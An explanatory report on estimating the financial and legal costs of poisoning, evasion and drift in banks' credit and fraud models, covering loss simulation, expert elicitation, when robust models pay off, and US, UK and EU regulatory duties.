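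Fraud models faced a sudden change in shopping when customers who had always paid in person began to buy online, which could make honest payments look like the use of a stolen card. Banks have published little about the cost of the extra false alarms. Training only on recent data would have helped the models adapt, but as Cohen and colleagues point out, it leaves much less data to learn from.

The credit model of Upstart, a US online lending platform, may also have been too cautious in the third quarter of 2025, when it responded to signs of economic weakness by approving fewer borrowers and raising rates. Upstart lowered its revenue forecast for the year by about $20 million, to $1.035 billion. That cut is a rough measure of the business it lost, but it doesn't show that the model was wrong. If the borrowers it turned away would have defaulted, the caution saved the investors who fund the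 loans more than it cost Upstart.

### Telling drift from an attack

A firm that knows the cause can choose the right remedy. Retraining on recent records usually helps with drift, but it makes poisoning worse. The tests below can help distinguish the two.

| Test | Result that suggests an attack | Why it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Compare the direction of the changed decisions | Nearly all favour the applicant or payer | A boom also makes applicants look safer |
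| Look for a common source | The errors share a broker, device or receiving account | A factory closure also affects one town, and gangs can spread their activity |
| Count cases just inside the cut-off | Many applicants barely pass | Honest applicants also adjust their requests when they know the rules |
| Compare the timing with outside events | Errors start soon after a model update, with no change in the economy | Criminals also take advantage of crises |
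| Check inputs against independent records | Stated incomes don't match payroll data | Some people make honest mistakes, and many inputs have no independent record |

Checking inputs gives the most direct evidence. If a lender asks 50 recent borrowers for proof of income and 15 can't document the income they stated, a weak economy is a poor explanation for the mismatch. But the check can't detect borrowers who really changed their behaviour to raise their score, such as by clearing a card balance for a week.

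Comparing groups can show that both causes are present. If the default rate rises from 5% to 8% among most brokers' clients and from 5% to 15% among one broker's, the economy probably explains about three of that broker's ten extra points. This assumes that the downturn affected both groups equally, which may be wrong if the broker serves a single industry.

If a firm suspects poisoning, it can retrain the model without the records from one source or period and test both versions on cases that investigators have checked by hand. If leaving out one broker's records makes the model much better at catching bad loans, the firm has reason to investigate them, though they could be honest records from an unusual group of customers. The test also needs checked cases from before the attack began, and the firm may not know when a slow attack started.

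## Estimating yearly losses and what a defence is worth

The estimates so far give the cost of a single attack or failure. To decide how much to spend on prevention, a firm also has to estimate how often such events happen.

Suppose a bank expects one serious attack or model failure every five years, or 0.2 a year. It expects half of these events to cost less than $2 million and a few to cost far more. Risk managers often describe such losses with a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithms of the losses follow a bell curve. A number called sigma sets how widely the losses spread. If sigma is 1.5, about two-thirds of the losses fall between $450,000 and $9 million, but rare, very large losses raise the mean to $6.2 million. At 0.2 events a year, the average yearly loss is $1.2 million.

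### Simulating many years

Few years would come close to that average, so the bank needs the whole range of possible years. *Calculation of aggregate loss distributions* (2010) sets out the simplest way to get it:

1. Draw the number of events in one year. The usual choice is a Poisson distribution, which assumes that one event doesn't make another more likely.
2. Draw a loss for each event and add the losses up.
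3. Repeat this many times and sort the yearly totals.

*Implementing Loss Distribution Approach for Operational Risk* (2009) recommends simulating at least 100,000 years to estimate the 99.9th percentile of annual losses, the level that losses exceed in only one year in 1,000.

In the example, about 82% of years have no event. The 95th percentile of yearly losses is near $5.5 million and the 99.9th is near $95 million. The 99.9th percentile can be checked by hand: events occur on average once in five years, or 200 times in 1,000 years, and one lognormal loss in 200 exceeds $95 million. In years with losses above that amount, the average loss is about $175 million.

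The Poisson assumption is doubtful for attacks, because a gang that succeeds will probably come back and others may copy it. If events cluster, the bank will have more quiet years and worse bad ones than the simulation predicts.

### How the tail depends on the chosen curve

The 99.9th percentile depends heavily on the spread and shape of the loss distribution. Every row in the table has 0.2 events a year and a median loss of $2 million. The log-logistic distribution resembles the lognormal but gives very large losses a higher probability.

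| Distribution of losses | Mean loss per event | Yearly average | 95th percentile | 99.9th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lognormal, sigma 1.0 | $3.3 million | $0.7 million | $4 million | $27 million |
| Lognormal, sigma 1.5 | $6.2 million | $1.2 million | $5.5 million | $95 million |
| Lognormal, sigma 2.0 | $14.8 million | $3.0 million | $8 million | $345 million |
| Log-logistic | $23.5 million | $4.7 million | $5.5 million | $260 million |

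A bank could not tell the second and fourth rows apart from any record it could keep. Under both curves, a quarter of losses exceed $5.5 million and a tenth exceed about $14 million or $15 million, depending on the curve. But a loss above $95 million occurs once in 1,000 years under the lognormal and once in about 340 years under the log-logistic. The yearly average is also almost four times as high under the log-logistic.

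Nobody could collect enough data to make the estimate precise. Shevchenko and Peters (2013), in *Loss Distribution Approach for Operational Risk Capital Modelling under Basel II*, calculated that estimating the 99.9th percentile to within 10% takes about 141,000 observed losses if losses are lognormal with a sigma of 2. With 1,000 losses, the margin of error is larger than the estimate. By the same formula, the bank in the example would need about 21,000 losses, which would take over 100,000 years to occur.

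Fitting a curve needs fewer losses, but the result is still uncertain because it depends on the choice of curve. If the bank had ten recorded losses and estimated a sigma of 1.5 from them, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 1.0 to 2.7. The 99.9th percentile would then be between $28 million and $2.3 billion, even if the median were known exactly. *On the Selection of Loss Severity Distributions to Model Operational Risk* (2021) warns that a bank's capital requirement may jump from year to year because a different family of curves fits best.

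A simulation can include this uncertainty. *Modeling operational risk data reported above a time-varying threshold* (2009) describes methods that let the rate and the spread vary as well as the losses. If the bank considers sigmas of 1.0, 1.5 and 2.0 equally likely and draws one of them before each simulated year, the 99.9th percentile is about $170 million, compared with $95 million when sigma is fixed at 1.5. It is higher because the years with a sigma of 2.0 produce most of the extreme losses.

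### Estimating a rate without any recorded events

A firm that has never recorded an attack on its models can still put an upper limit on the attack rate. If attacks occur $\lambda$ times a year on average, the chance of seeing none in ten years is $e^{-10\lambda}$, which falls to 5% when $\lambda$ is 0.3. A firm that has seen no attacks in ten years can therefore rule out a rate above about 0.3 a year with 95% confidence. With an average loss of $6.2 million per attack, its expected cost could still be as high as $1.8 million a year.

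The ten firm-years can come from one firm over ten years or from five similar firms over two. Fifty firms with no events in ten years would lower the limit to 0.006 a year. This calculation assumes that firms recognise every attack, which the sparse public record gives little reason to believe. If they recognise only half, the limit doubles.

Shared loss databases leave out losses below a threshold, such as €20,000 in one run by a consortium of banks, so the typical loss looks larger than it is. Shevchenko and Peters add that the records usually omit banks that collapsed, which hides some of the worst losses. They also show that the number of events is a poor predictor of the money lost. In US banks' records from 1999 to 2004, fraud by outsiders made up 39% of events but 5% of the money lost, while failures involving clients, products and business practices made up 9% of events and 80% of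 the money.

Bayesian methods combine a short record with an expert's opinion by treating the opinion as earlier data. For example, an expert may estimate 0.2 events a year before the bank records ten years without an event. If the bank counts the opinion as one event in five years, the combined estimate is 1/15, or 0.07 events a year. If it counts the opinion as ten events in 50 years, the combined estimate is 10/60, or 0.17. The bank has to choose how much weight to give the opinion, and should report its choice.

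### Asking experts

Scenario analysis is the usual way to fill the gaps. Managers and risk specialists consider past events, weaknesses and planned controls, then estimate how often a loss might occur and how large it might be. Many of them know little statistics, so the wording of the questions matters. According to Shevchenko and Peters, the few published studies suggest that experts in operational risk understand questions about how often a loss will exceed a given amount.

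Two such answers are enough to fit the example's curve. Suppose an expert accepts the rate of 0.2 events a year and expects a loss above $2 million once every ten years and one above $20 million once every 100 years. The median loss is then $2 million and sigma is 1.4, which puts the 99.9th percentile at about $74 million. If the expert says 50 years instead of 100, the 99.9th percentile rises to about $205 million. Few people could justify choosing one of those answers over the other, so the bank should report the results for both.

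Structured methods are designed to reduce the influence of confident or senior people. In the IDEA protocol (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate), each expert gives a private estimate, the group discusses the answers, and each expert then gives a second private estimate before the results are combined. Experts give the lowest and highest plausible values as well as a best guess. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) explains that the protocol's sequence of questions helps reduce overconfidence.

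*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) used this protocol with nine cybersecurity experts. Each expert had to give 50 estimates, with ranges and reasons, for a single model of ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized firms, and the process takes weeks or months. The expected loss can also depend on how a firm combines the answers. If three experts estimate 0.02, 0.2 and 0.5 attacks a year, the ordinary average is 0.24, but the geometric mean, which gives less weight to the highest answer, is 0.13. Using the geometric mean instead of the ordinary average nearly halves the expected loss.

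Participants at the workshop summarised in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) noted that few experts understand both AI and the field at risk. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) studies the use of language models to simulate a panel of experts at lower cost. The workshop report cites evidence that language models give coherent and plausible estimates of cybersecurity risks, but such estimates can still be wrong, and existing forecasting benchmarks don't test the specialised questions that matter most here.

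### How banks record these losses

Banks generally record losses from attacks and model failures as **operational risk**. The definition published by the Bank for International Settlements covers losses from failures of a bank's own processes, staff or systems, and from outside events. It includes legal risk, and so some fines, but excludes damage to the bank's reputation.

Under the earlier Basel II rules, banks could use simulations like the one above to set their own capital at the 99.9th percentile. Cope, Mignola and colleagues, in *Challenges and pitfalls in measuring operational risk from loss data*, examined whether the available data could support this and found many of the problems insurmountable. The current Basel rules replace internal models with a formula. US regulators proposed a similar change for the largest banks in March 2026, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Regulators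 release proposals to ease bank capital requirements* (2026). Mondaq's *Basel III Endgame Evolution* (2026) reports that the aim is to avoid the uncertainty and volatility of the model-based methods. Simulation is still useful for comparing defences, because the comparison can be right even if the estimate of the extreme percentile is wrong.

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *Standardised approach* bases required capital on the size of a bank's business and, for larger banks, adjusts it for average losses over ten years. For a bank whose losses are typical for its size, one €10 million loss adds about €4.4 million to required capital while it remains in the ten-year record. National supervisors can switch this adjustment off.

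Under the same standard, banks need not record loss events below €20,000, but they must group losses with a common root cause into one event. If evasion lets through 400 frauds of €250 each, the bank should therefore record one loss of €100,000, even though each payment is far below the threshold. Banks must also record the date they discovered the event, the date the loss reached their accounts and, if known, the date the event began. The time between the start of the event and its discovery is the detection delay.

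The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation* (2026), in force since 23 September 2026 according to Regulation Tomorrow (2026), sorts losses more finely, giving each event one category and as many tags as apply. Altering records inside the bank's systems to poison a model counts as data theft and manipulation if an outsider does it, and as internal fraud if an employee does. A customer who lies to a credit model commits client fraud. Errors in a model's design or assumptions, including errors in AI components, have their own category, as does the use of a sound model in the wrong context, which would fit some cases of drift. The fraud categories don't distinguish a deceived model from a deceived employee, so a bank that wants to count attacks on its models has to record them separately.

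Loans obtained by deception are easy to count twice, because a default caused by fraud is also a credit loss. The Basel standard requires banks to leave such a loss out of their operational-loss records if their capital calculation for credit risk already covers it, and to include it otherwise. The dishonest broker in the earlier example caused €129,600 of losses from defaults. If the lender's credit losses already include that sum, adding it again as an operational loss overstates the total by the same amount. But a lender that values a new defence using only its operational-loss records will miss any frauds it booked as ordinary bad debts.

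### When is a robust model worth its errors?

Robust models are harder to fool, but they usually make more mistakes on ordinary cases and cost more to train. Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025) argue in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* that most companies don't need robust models yet, because the extra mistakes would cost them more than the attacks.

Their argument rests on a simple cost model. Let $A$ be the ordinary model's accuracy and $z$ the accuracy that the robust model gives up. A share $p$ of all decisions are attacks. An ordinary error costs $c_n$ and a successful attack costs $c_a$. Every attack on the ordinary model succeeds, while an attack on the robust model succeeds only as often as that model errs anyway. The average costs per decision are then

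$$\text{ordinary: } c_n(1-p)(1-A) + c_a\,p$$

$$\text{robust: } c_n(1-p)(1-A+z) + c_a\,p\,(1-A+z).$$

Setting the two equal and solving for $z$ gives the largest loss of accuracy that is worth accepting:

$$z = \frac{c_a\,p\,A}{c_n(1-p) + c_a\,p}.$$

As printed, one of the paper's general equations is missing a $z$ and another has a wrong sign, but its example with equal costs is correct. The table gives the tolerable loss of accuracy, in percentage points, for a model that is 95% accurate.

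| Share of decisions that are attacks | Attack costs the same as an ordinary error | Attack costs 10 times as much | Attack costs 100 times as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| 0.1% | 0.1 | 0.9 | 8.6 |
| 1% | 0.95 | 8.7 | 48 |

If the attack rate is 1% and an attack costs as much as an ordinary error, a robust model has to be at least 94.05% accurate to be worthwhile. If an attack costs ten times as much, 86.3% is enough. A firm that doesn't know whether its attacks cost twice or 20 times as much as ordinary errors therefore can't use the formula to decide whether to adopt a robust model.

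Raff, Benaroch and Farris also write that robustness helps most when the ordinary model is least accurate. Their own analysis implies the opposite, because the tolerable loss grows with the ordinary model's accuracy, $A$. They also assume that every attack succeeds, which favours robust models, but they cite experiments in which attackers with imperfect knowledge succeeded at most 33% of the time. At that rate, if attacks make up 1% of cases and costs are equal, the tolerable loss falls from 0.95 points to 0.28.

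Training costs matter less for most financial models than the paper suggests. It puts the computing needed for robust training at 100 to over 1,000 times the normal amount, which is a serious obstacle for a large image model. But if a credit model on tabular records takes $10 of computing to train, a thousandfold increase raises the cost to only $10,000, spread over every decision the model makes.

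For fraud detection, the limit is more useful when expressed as a number of wrongly declined payments. In the earlier example of a firm with a million payments a month, evasion cost $100,000 a month and each wrongly declined payment cost $8. If the evasion never stopped, a robust model that prevented it could wrongly decline another 12,500 payments a month, or 1.25% of all payments, before it cost more than it saved. If evasion occurred in only one month a year, the limit would be about 0.1%.

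### Attackers respond to defences

The formula treats $p$ as fixed and equal across the firm, but attackers look for weak points. Suppose 1% of a lender's applications are attacks, and all of them come through a broker channel that handles 5% of applications. Attacks then make up 20% of that channel. With equal costs, the tolerable loss of accuracy is 19 points in the broker channel and zero in every other channel. The lender should consider a robust model for broker applications only, an option it would miss if it used the firm-wide 1%.

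Attackers also try more often when attacks succeed, as in the payment example, so a low $p$ today may mean only that nobody has found the gap yet. It may also mean that the existing defence works, and $p$ would rise if the firm removed the defence because $p$ was low. A robust model can also push attackers towards an easier route, such as a weak identity check, and the firm then saves less than the formula predicts.

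Raff, Benaroch and Farris estimated $p$ for different attacks by judgement. They treat evasion by outsiders with limited knowledge as realistic and put the chance of poisoning close to zero. The estimate for poisoning fits poorly with the simulated Italian bank, where fraudsters poisoned the model by committing frauds that nobody reported. They also make an exception for banks and other financial institutions, which they say face continuous attacks because the rewards are so high. They expect attacks on models to become the easiest route for attackers in time if firms improve only their other security. They recommend that companies at least plan for robustness in the long term, so the paper's title is a poor summary of their advice to a bank.

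### Comparing the alternatives

Defences reduce losses in different ways, which the simulation can show. The table uses the same bank as before, with 0.2 events a year, a median loss of $2 million and a sigma of 1.5.

| Effect of the defence | Yearly average | 99.9th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| None | $1.2 million | $95 million |
| Halves the number of events | $0.6 million | $66 million |
| Halves the loss from every event | $0.6 million | $48 million |
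| Stops every event at $10 million | $0.7 million | about $16 million |

Each defence saves an average of $0.5 million to $0.6 million a year before its own costs. The cap saves slightly less on average than the others, but it reduces losses by far the most in the worst years. If a $95 million loss would endanger a bank, the bank should be willing to pay more for the cap than the cap saves on average. The cap also makes the estimate depend less on the shape of the tail, which is the part that can't be determined from data.

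A lender could set **limits on amounts**, such as allowing a new broker only 50 loans of €10,000 until the first borrowers have had time to miss payments. This would have cut the net loss caused by the dishonest broker from about €56,000 to €20,000, but the lender would also have turned away some business from honest brokers. The lender can set limits without knowing how the attack works, but an attacker who can open many accounts or pose as many brokers can get round them.

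Extra verification reduces the number of successful attacks and is usually cheaper if the firm targets it. If proof of income costs €20 to check, checking all 24,000 loans that the same lender makes in a year would cost €480,000, far more than the €112,000 a year lost to one such broker. If the stated income determined approval for only 2,000 of those loans, checking just those would cost €40,000 and still cover every case in which a false income changes the decision.

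**Human review** of the highest scores misses successful evasion, and random checks of the rest are expensive. In the payment example, evasion leaves 800 missed frauds among about a million payments, so at $5 a review the firm would spend around $6,000 to find one $250 fraud. Review makes more sense for large payments, where catching one fraud can pay for hundreds of checks.

Small-scale random checks are still worth doing because they help to estimate $p$, and Raff, Benaroch and Farris recommend them to every firm for this reason. If a firm carefully checks 1,000 random decisions and finds no attack, the share of attacks is probably below 0.3%, by the same reasoning as for the ten years without an event. With equal costs and 95% accuracy, the firm should then give up no more than about 0.3 points of accuracy for a robust model. The limit holds only if the checkers would recognise an attack.

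**Robust training** adds no step for customers or staff. Its drawbacks, such as the extra false alarms in the Italian bank simulation, are harder to see. Raff, Benaroch and Farris conclude from their case studies that it is most useful when a data theft has exposed the model, or when attackers can study a copy of the software, as they can with antivirus programs. A lender normally keeps its model on its own servers, but a broker who submits hundreds of applications can slowly learn much of what a copy would reveal.

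## Identifying regulatory and legal consequences

Regulators and courts penalise a bank for what it did or failed to do, not for the attack on its model, which is usually a crime against the bank. For example, the bank may have left a known weakness open, reported the attack late, or treated customers unlawfully because of the model's errors. The legal consequences do not depend directly on how much money the bank lost, so an assessor has to work them out separately.

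The work starts from the changed decisions behind the loss estimate. For each kind of changed decision, the assessor establishes four things:

1. **The duty.** Which law, rule or contract governs the decision, and in which country.
2. **The trigger.** What exactly breaches the duty. A wrong decision is often not enough.
3. **The evidence.** Which records would show whether the firm met the duty, and whether it still has them.
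4. **The result.** Repayment or other remediation, a restriction on the business, a fine, or a private claim.

For example, when criminals trick a UK customer into sending money and the bank's fraud model misses the payment, the bank normally has to refund the customer within five business days. If it refunds on time, it has lost money but met this duty. Taking three months would break the rule, however good the model is. The relevant evidence is therefore the dates of the claim and the refund rather than the model's scores.

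### A known weakness at Two Sigma

Two Sigma, a New York firm that manages more than $60 billion, trades on forecasts from computer models. Two Sigma employees had recognised weaknesses in some of these models by March 2019, according to the US securities regulator (SEC, 2025). Carlton Fields' *Builder of Investment Models Deviates From Blueprint* reports that staff could change the settings of models in live use, and that employees had warned senior managers about this.

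Two Sigma took no action until June 2022, when an employee accidentally overwrote several models' settings. Global Trading's *Two Sigma fined US$90m by SEC over trading model scandal* reports that the firm reversed the changes before the market opened, restricted certain engineers' access, and required written requests for changes. But a model developer had been altering settings since November 2021 and continued until August 2023. The developer made some changes undetected and submitted requests for others, knowing that nobody would examine the requests closely.

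The settings controlled how far a model's forecasts could overlap with those of the firm's other models. A second model that repeats the first adds no information and only makes the same bets larger. The developer allegedly loosened this control in live models to make them look more profitable than they were and so earn more. US authorities put the resulting pay at $23.5 million, according to Stempel of Reuters. The alleged conduct changed the settings of finished models and left their inputs and training data alone, so it was strictly neither evasion nor poisoning. The firm's legal position would be much the same if it had been either.

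The changes affected 14 models. Some clients lost about $165 million, while others made unintended gains of more than $400 million. The net gain across clients was over $235 million, so an assessor who looked only at the firm's total returns would have found no harm. Two Sigma repaid the $165 million during the SEC's investigation and agreed in January 2025 to pay $90 million in penalties, without admitting or denying the findings.

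The SEC charged the firm with breaching its duty to clients by failing to reasonably address weaknesses it knew about, and with compliance and supervision failures. It also charged the firm with violating the rule that protects whistleblowers, so the $90 million wasn't for the model failures alone.

The developer, Jian Wu, faces separate proceedings. In September 2025 the SEC filed a civil case, announced in *Quantitative Model Developer Charged with Defrauding Registered Investment Advisers* (2025), and prosecutors unsealed an indictment for wire fraud, securities fraud and money laundering. Prosecutors described Wu as a fugitive, and the allegations remain unproven.

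The first alleged change came 32 months after employees recognised the weakness. The date they recognised it matters more to the firm's liability than the size of any change the developer made. An assessor should therefore look for internal warnings, old audit findings and unfinished repairs before calculating anything.

### The US guidance on model risk

In 2011, US bank supervisors set out their expectations for models in a document called SR 11-7. On 17 April 2026, they replaced it with SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits, issued the same text. Papers that cite SR 11-7 as the current US standard are out of date. The table draws partly on the comparison in Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul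 Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026).

| Subject | SR 11-7 and related documents | SR 26-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Model risk | Potential for adverse consequences from decisions based on wrong or misused outputs | Potential for adverse *financial* consequences, including from decisions based on outputs |
| Banks mainly concerned | Assets of $1 billion or more | Assets over $30 billion |
| Independent checking | Detailed advice on separating checkers from developers | The rigour of the check matters more than the organisation chart |
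| Money-laundering models | A separate statement from 2021 | No separate statement |
| Generative and agentic AI | No specific treatment | Excluded |

The word "financial" narrows the definition of model risk. If a corrupted model rejects 150 creditworthy applicants, they may suffer badly while the bank loses only a little interest, so the model risk is small under the new definition. Other laws still protect the applicants. The agencies also now limit "model" to complex methods and exclude fixed rules. A system that flags every cash deposit just below a reporting limit would therefore fall outside the guidance, although anti-money-laundering law still applies to it.

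The agencies ask banks to consider the combined risk of models that share data, assumptions or methods. If poisoned repayment records fed both a lender's approval model and the model that sets its reserves for bad debts, the lender would approve loans it should refuse and set aside too little to cover the losses. An assessor who examined each model alone would miss that both errors came from the same data.

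SR 26-2 does not mention attacks, poisoning or deliberate manipulation. Its closest passages cover the quality of inputs, the misuse of sound models, and the comparison of predictions with outcomes. A bank that follows them might catch a poisoned model, but only if the poisoning affects the results it monitors. Poisoning may not show in AUC, which stayed high throughout the backdoor experiment on LendingClub loans.

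The guidance excludes generative AI (models that produce text or images) and agentic AI (systems that take actions themselves), but it still covers most of the models discussed so far. For example, it covers a conventional credit-scoring model but not a language-model agent that reads news and places trades. The agencies expect banks to determine the controls for excluded systems through their general risk management.

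The guidance isn't enforceable, and the agencies state that a bank won't face supervisory criticism for failing to follow it. The FDIC's *Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance* (2026) narrows this, stating that non-compliance "alone" will not bring criticism. A footnote in the guidance still allows for action if poor management of model risk leads to a violation of law or an "unsafe or unsound practice".

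### When weak controls become an unsafe practice

The scope of that footnote narrowed within months. The OCC's *Unsafe or Unsound Practices and Matters Requiring Attention* (2026) explains a rule that the OCC and FDIC issued in August, effective 2 November. To be unsafe or unsound, a practice must now depart from generally accepted standards of prudent operation. It must also have materially harmed the bank's financial condition, be likely to do so if it continues, or be likely to present a material risk of loss to the deposit insurance fund.

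Most attacks are improbable in any one year, so a test that requires harm to be "likely" is hard to meet. The Federal Register (2026) records objections that the test would stop supervisors from acting on rare but severe risks. The agencies had invited views on setting a percentage, such as 10% or 51%, but adopted "likely" as proposed. The bank in the earlier simulation expected one serious event every five years, with a median loss of $2 million. An examiner might struggle to show that material harm was likely, even if the bank's defences were careless, but could point to actual harm after a $95 million loss.

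Examiners can still issue a "matter requiring attention", a formal finding that management must address. To do so, they need only show an imprudent practice that could reasonably be expected to cause material harm, or an actual violation of banking law. For lesser concerns, they can make informal observations that the bank is free to ignore. The Federal Reserve did not join the rule but has adopted comparable standards through guidance, according to Crowell & Moring's *OCC and FDIC Redefine "Unsafe or Unsound Practices"* (2026).

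The bank's size also matters. A poisoned model that costs $300,000 would take 0.06% of the annual profit of a bank earning $500 million, but 15% at a bank earning $2 million. The agencies left individuals out of the new definition because one employee can rarely do material harm to a large bank. Someone who deliberately corrupts a large bank's model is therefore still judged by the older standards, even if the bank has committed no unsafe practice.

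### After the announced request for information

When the agencies published SR 26-2, they planned to ask banks about their use of AI "in the near future", according to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026). In July, CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) still described this joint request as planned. CNA's *US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies*, citing unnamed sources, reports that examiners were already asking during ordinary inspections how banks used AI in lending, identity checks and sanctions screening.

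State and federal bank regulators then acted separately. In September, the umbrella group for state supervisors, who oversee about 79% of US banks, published questions and risk tiers for examiners (Pape, 2026, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*). The FDIC asked for views on its technology inspections, including how to assess banks' responses to AI threats (FedScoop, *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow*).

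On 4 November the OCC (2026) gave its examiners a framework for "super intelligence", the US government's new term for AI. Unlike the April guidance, it addresses deliberate attacks. *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that the framework lists data poisoning, model poisoning and prompt injection among the threats, and *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Banks' Use of "Super Intelligence"* (National Law Review, 2026) adds that it encourages testing with adversarial inputs.

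The framework creates no new requirements, however, and the OCC considers it more applicable to generative and agentic AI. Conventional models, such as a credit model trained on loan records, remain mainly under the April guidance. That guidance doesn't cover poisoning, which is odd given that the framework covers it for a customer-service chatbot. A bank can still use the OCC's list of threats for its credit model, which would help it show after an incident that it had acted prudently.

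Under SR 26-2, a bank that buys a model from a supplier should still check and monitor it, even if the supplier keeps the code secret. In September the agencies proposed looser guidance on suppliers, and they would not take action solely because a bank failed to follow it, according to The Paypers' *US agencies propose third-party risk guidance* (2026). The contract may let the bank recover some of its losses from the supplier, but customers and regulators will normally turn to the bank first.

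### British and European rules

The UK's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises banks' soundness, set out its expectations on model risk in SS1/23, a statement that has applied since May 2024 to banks that use their own models to calculate capital. The PRA defines model risk more broadly than US supervisors now do, including breaches of law and damage to reputation. It also expects each bank to make a named senior manager responsible for model risk, so an investigator knows whom to ask about an ignored warning. Although SS1/23 contains expectations rather than rules, the PRA can fine a bank whose poor controls breach its general rules on care and risk management.

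The EU's AI Act is the most explicit of these laws about attacks. It classes AI that assesses individuals' creditworthiness as high-risk, and Article 15 requires such systems to resist attempts by outsiders to alter their outputs or performance. Where appropriate, the measures must cover the attacks that the technical literature calls poisoning (corrupting training data or components) and evasion (inputs designed to cause mistakes).

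The Act exempts AI used to detect financial fraud from this category, which also doesn't include models that score companies or trade shares. Article 15 requires measures appropriate to the risk, but doesn't require them to stop every attack. A lender that tested its model against false incomes and controlled access to its training records could therefore suffer an attack without breaching the article, while a lender with no such measures could be in breach even if no one had attacked it.

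These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In May 2026 EU lawmakers agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring, so a model poisoned today can't breach Article 15. Models already in use by then will be exempt unless the lender significantly changes their design, and it is unclear whether routine retraining would count. Once the duties apply, breaches can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

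### Reporting in time

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied to financial firms since January 2025, requires them to report major technology incidents. An event counts as an incident only if it compromises the security of the firm's systems, as when an intruder alters the repayment records used to train a model. Model drift does not qualify, and neither does a borrower lying on an application form, because in both cases the system works as designed.

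Such an incident counts as major if it affects critical services and either involves malicious access that could lead to data losses or crosses at least two of several thresholds. These thresholds include costs above €100,000 and damage to the integrity of important data. The firm must send a first notice within four hours of classifying the incident as major, and no later than 24 hours after becoming aware of it. An interim report follows within 72 hours, and a final report within a month after that.

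Poisoning is hard to report on this timetable. Suppose an analyst notices strange defaults in March, suspects altered records in May and proves it in July. A supervisor may ask whether the firm became "aware" in May. The firm's defence would depend on dated notes showing what the analyst knew and whom they told. If the altered records concern identifiable borrowers, EU data protection law may also require notice within 72 hours, because unauthorised alteration, like a leak, counts as a data breach.

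US banks must notify their regulator within 36 hours of determining that an incident has materially disrupted their operations or is reasonably likely to. A poisoned model that approves 200 bad loans unnoticed would probably not meet that threshold. A bank that operates in both the US and Europe could therefore have to report the same attack in Frankfurt but not in New York.

### Refused applicants and their right to reasons

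US law prohibits lenders from discriminating by race, sex, age and several other characteristics. If an outsider poisons a lender's model, the lender didn't intend to discriminate, so its liability depends on whether unequal effects are enough. Since 2025 federal regulators have been abandoning claims based on unequal effects, but some states still pursue them. In July 2025, in a case that involved no attack, Massachusetts reached a $2.5 million settlement with the student lender Earnest over allegations that included unequal effects from its AI lending model. British and EU law also recognise indirect discrimination, although a firm may be able to justify it.

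A US lender also has a separate duty to give a refused applicant the specific main reasons for the refusal, normally within 30 days of receiving a complete application. If a poisoned model mistakenly refuses someone because of a short employment history, a notice giving that reason is still accurate. The lender breaches the duty when the notice gives reasons the model didn't use, which can happen if the lender generates explanations from an older version of the model.

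EU consumers whose credit assessment is automated can ask for an explanation and a human review, under rules that member states had to apply from 20 November 2026. A reviewer who looks only at a poisoned model's score will repeat the model's error, so reviewers have to check the applicant's income and debts themselves.

To remedy an error, a lender has to find everyone affected, including people who never complained. For AI errors, the OCC's framework suggests identifying all of these people, assessing the harm to each and independently verifying the result, according to Legal 500's *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk* (2026). This requires the old model, its training data and the original applications. A lender that overwrites each model when it retrains may be unable to show who was wrongly refused credit.

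### Missed money laundering

US banks must run a reasonably designed anti-money-laundering programme and normally report suspicious activity within 30 days of detecting it. A bank is in breach if its monitoring is inadequate or if its staff see warning signs and do not report them, but not merely because launderers evade a well-run detection model.

The consequences can be large even when nobody has deceived a model and the bank has not lost the money involved, as TD Bank's case shows. In October 2024 the bank pleaded guilty in the United States and agreed to pay about $3.1 billion, and the OCC capped the size of its US retail business. From 2018 to April 2024 its automated monitoring had left out 92% of its transactions by value, and three criminal networks had moved more than $670 million through its accounts.

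### A poisoned credit model, duty by duty

Suppose an employee of a US lender with an EU branch works with a fraud ring and marks the ring's old defaults as repaid. To keep the overall default rate steady, they also mark an equal number of repaid loans from one district as defaults. After retraining on these records, the lender's model approves 200 of the ring's applicants, each with a 30% risk of default, and rejects 150 creditworthy applicants from the district, many of whom belong to one ethnic minority.

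If a repaid loan earns $600 and a default loses $6,000, as before, the bad approvals cost the lender $276,000. If the 150 refused applicants have a 5% risk of default, the lender also forgoes $40,500 in expected profit, which brings the direct loss to about $316,500.

| Event | Duty | What triggers a breach | Evidence needed | Possible result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The ring gets loans | Prudent operation | Imprudent controls, with actual or likely material financial harm | Access logs, model checks, earlier warnings, size of the loss | Formal finding, order, lending restriction or fine |
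| Sound applicants are refused | Fair lending | Intended discrimination, or unequal effects where the law recognises them | The same applications scored by a clean model, with results by group | New offers, compensation, fine or private claim |
| Applicants receive reasons | Explanation | Missing, late or inaccurate reasons | Stored notices and the model version behind each | Corrected notices, fine or private claim |
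| The ring moves the money | Money-laundering controls | Inadequate monitoring or unreported suspicion | Alerts, investigators' notes and dates | Review of past transfers, fine or limit on growth |
| The lender finds altered records | Incident reporting | A missed deadline once the reporting test is met | A dated record of who knew what | Order or fine |
| The EU branch uses the model | AI Act, Article 15, from December 2027 | No appropriate measures against poisoning | Test results and technical records | Fine, or withdrawal of the model |

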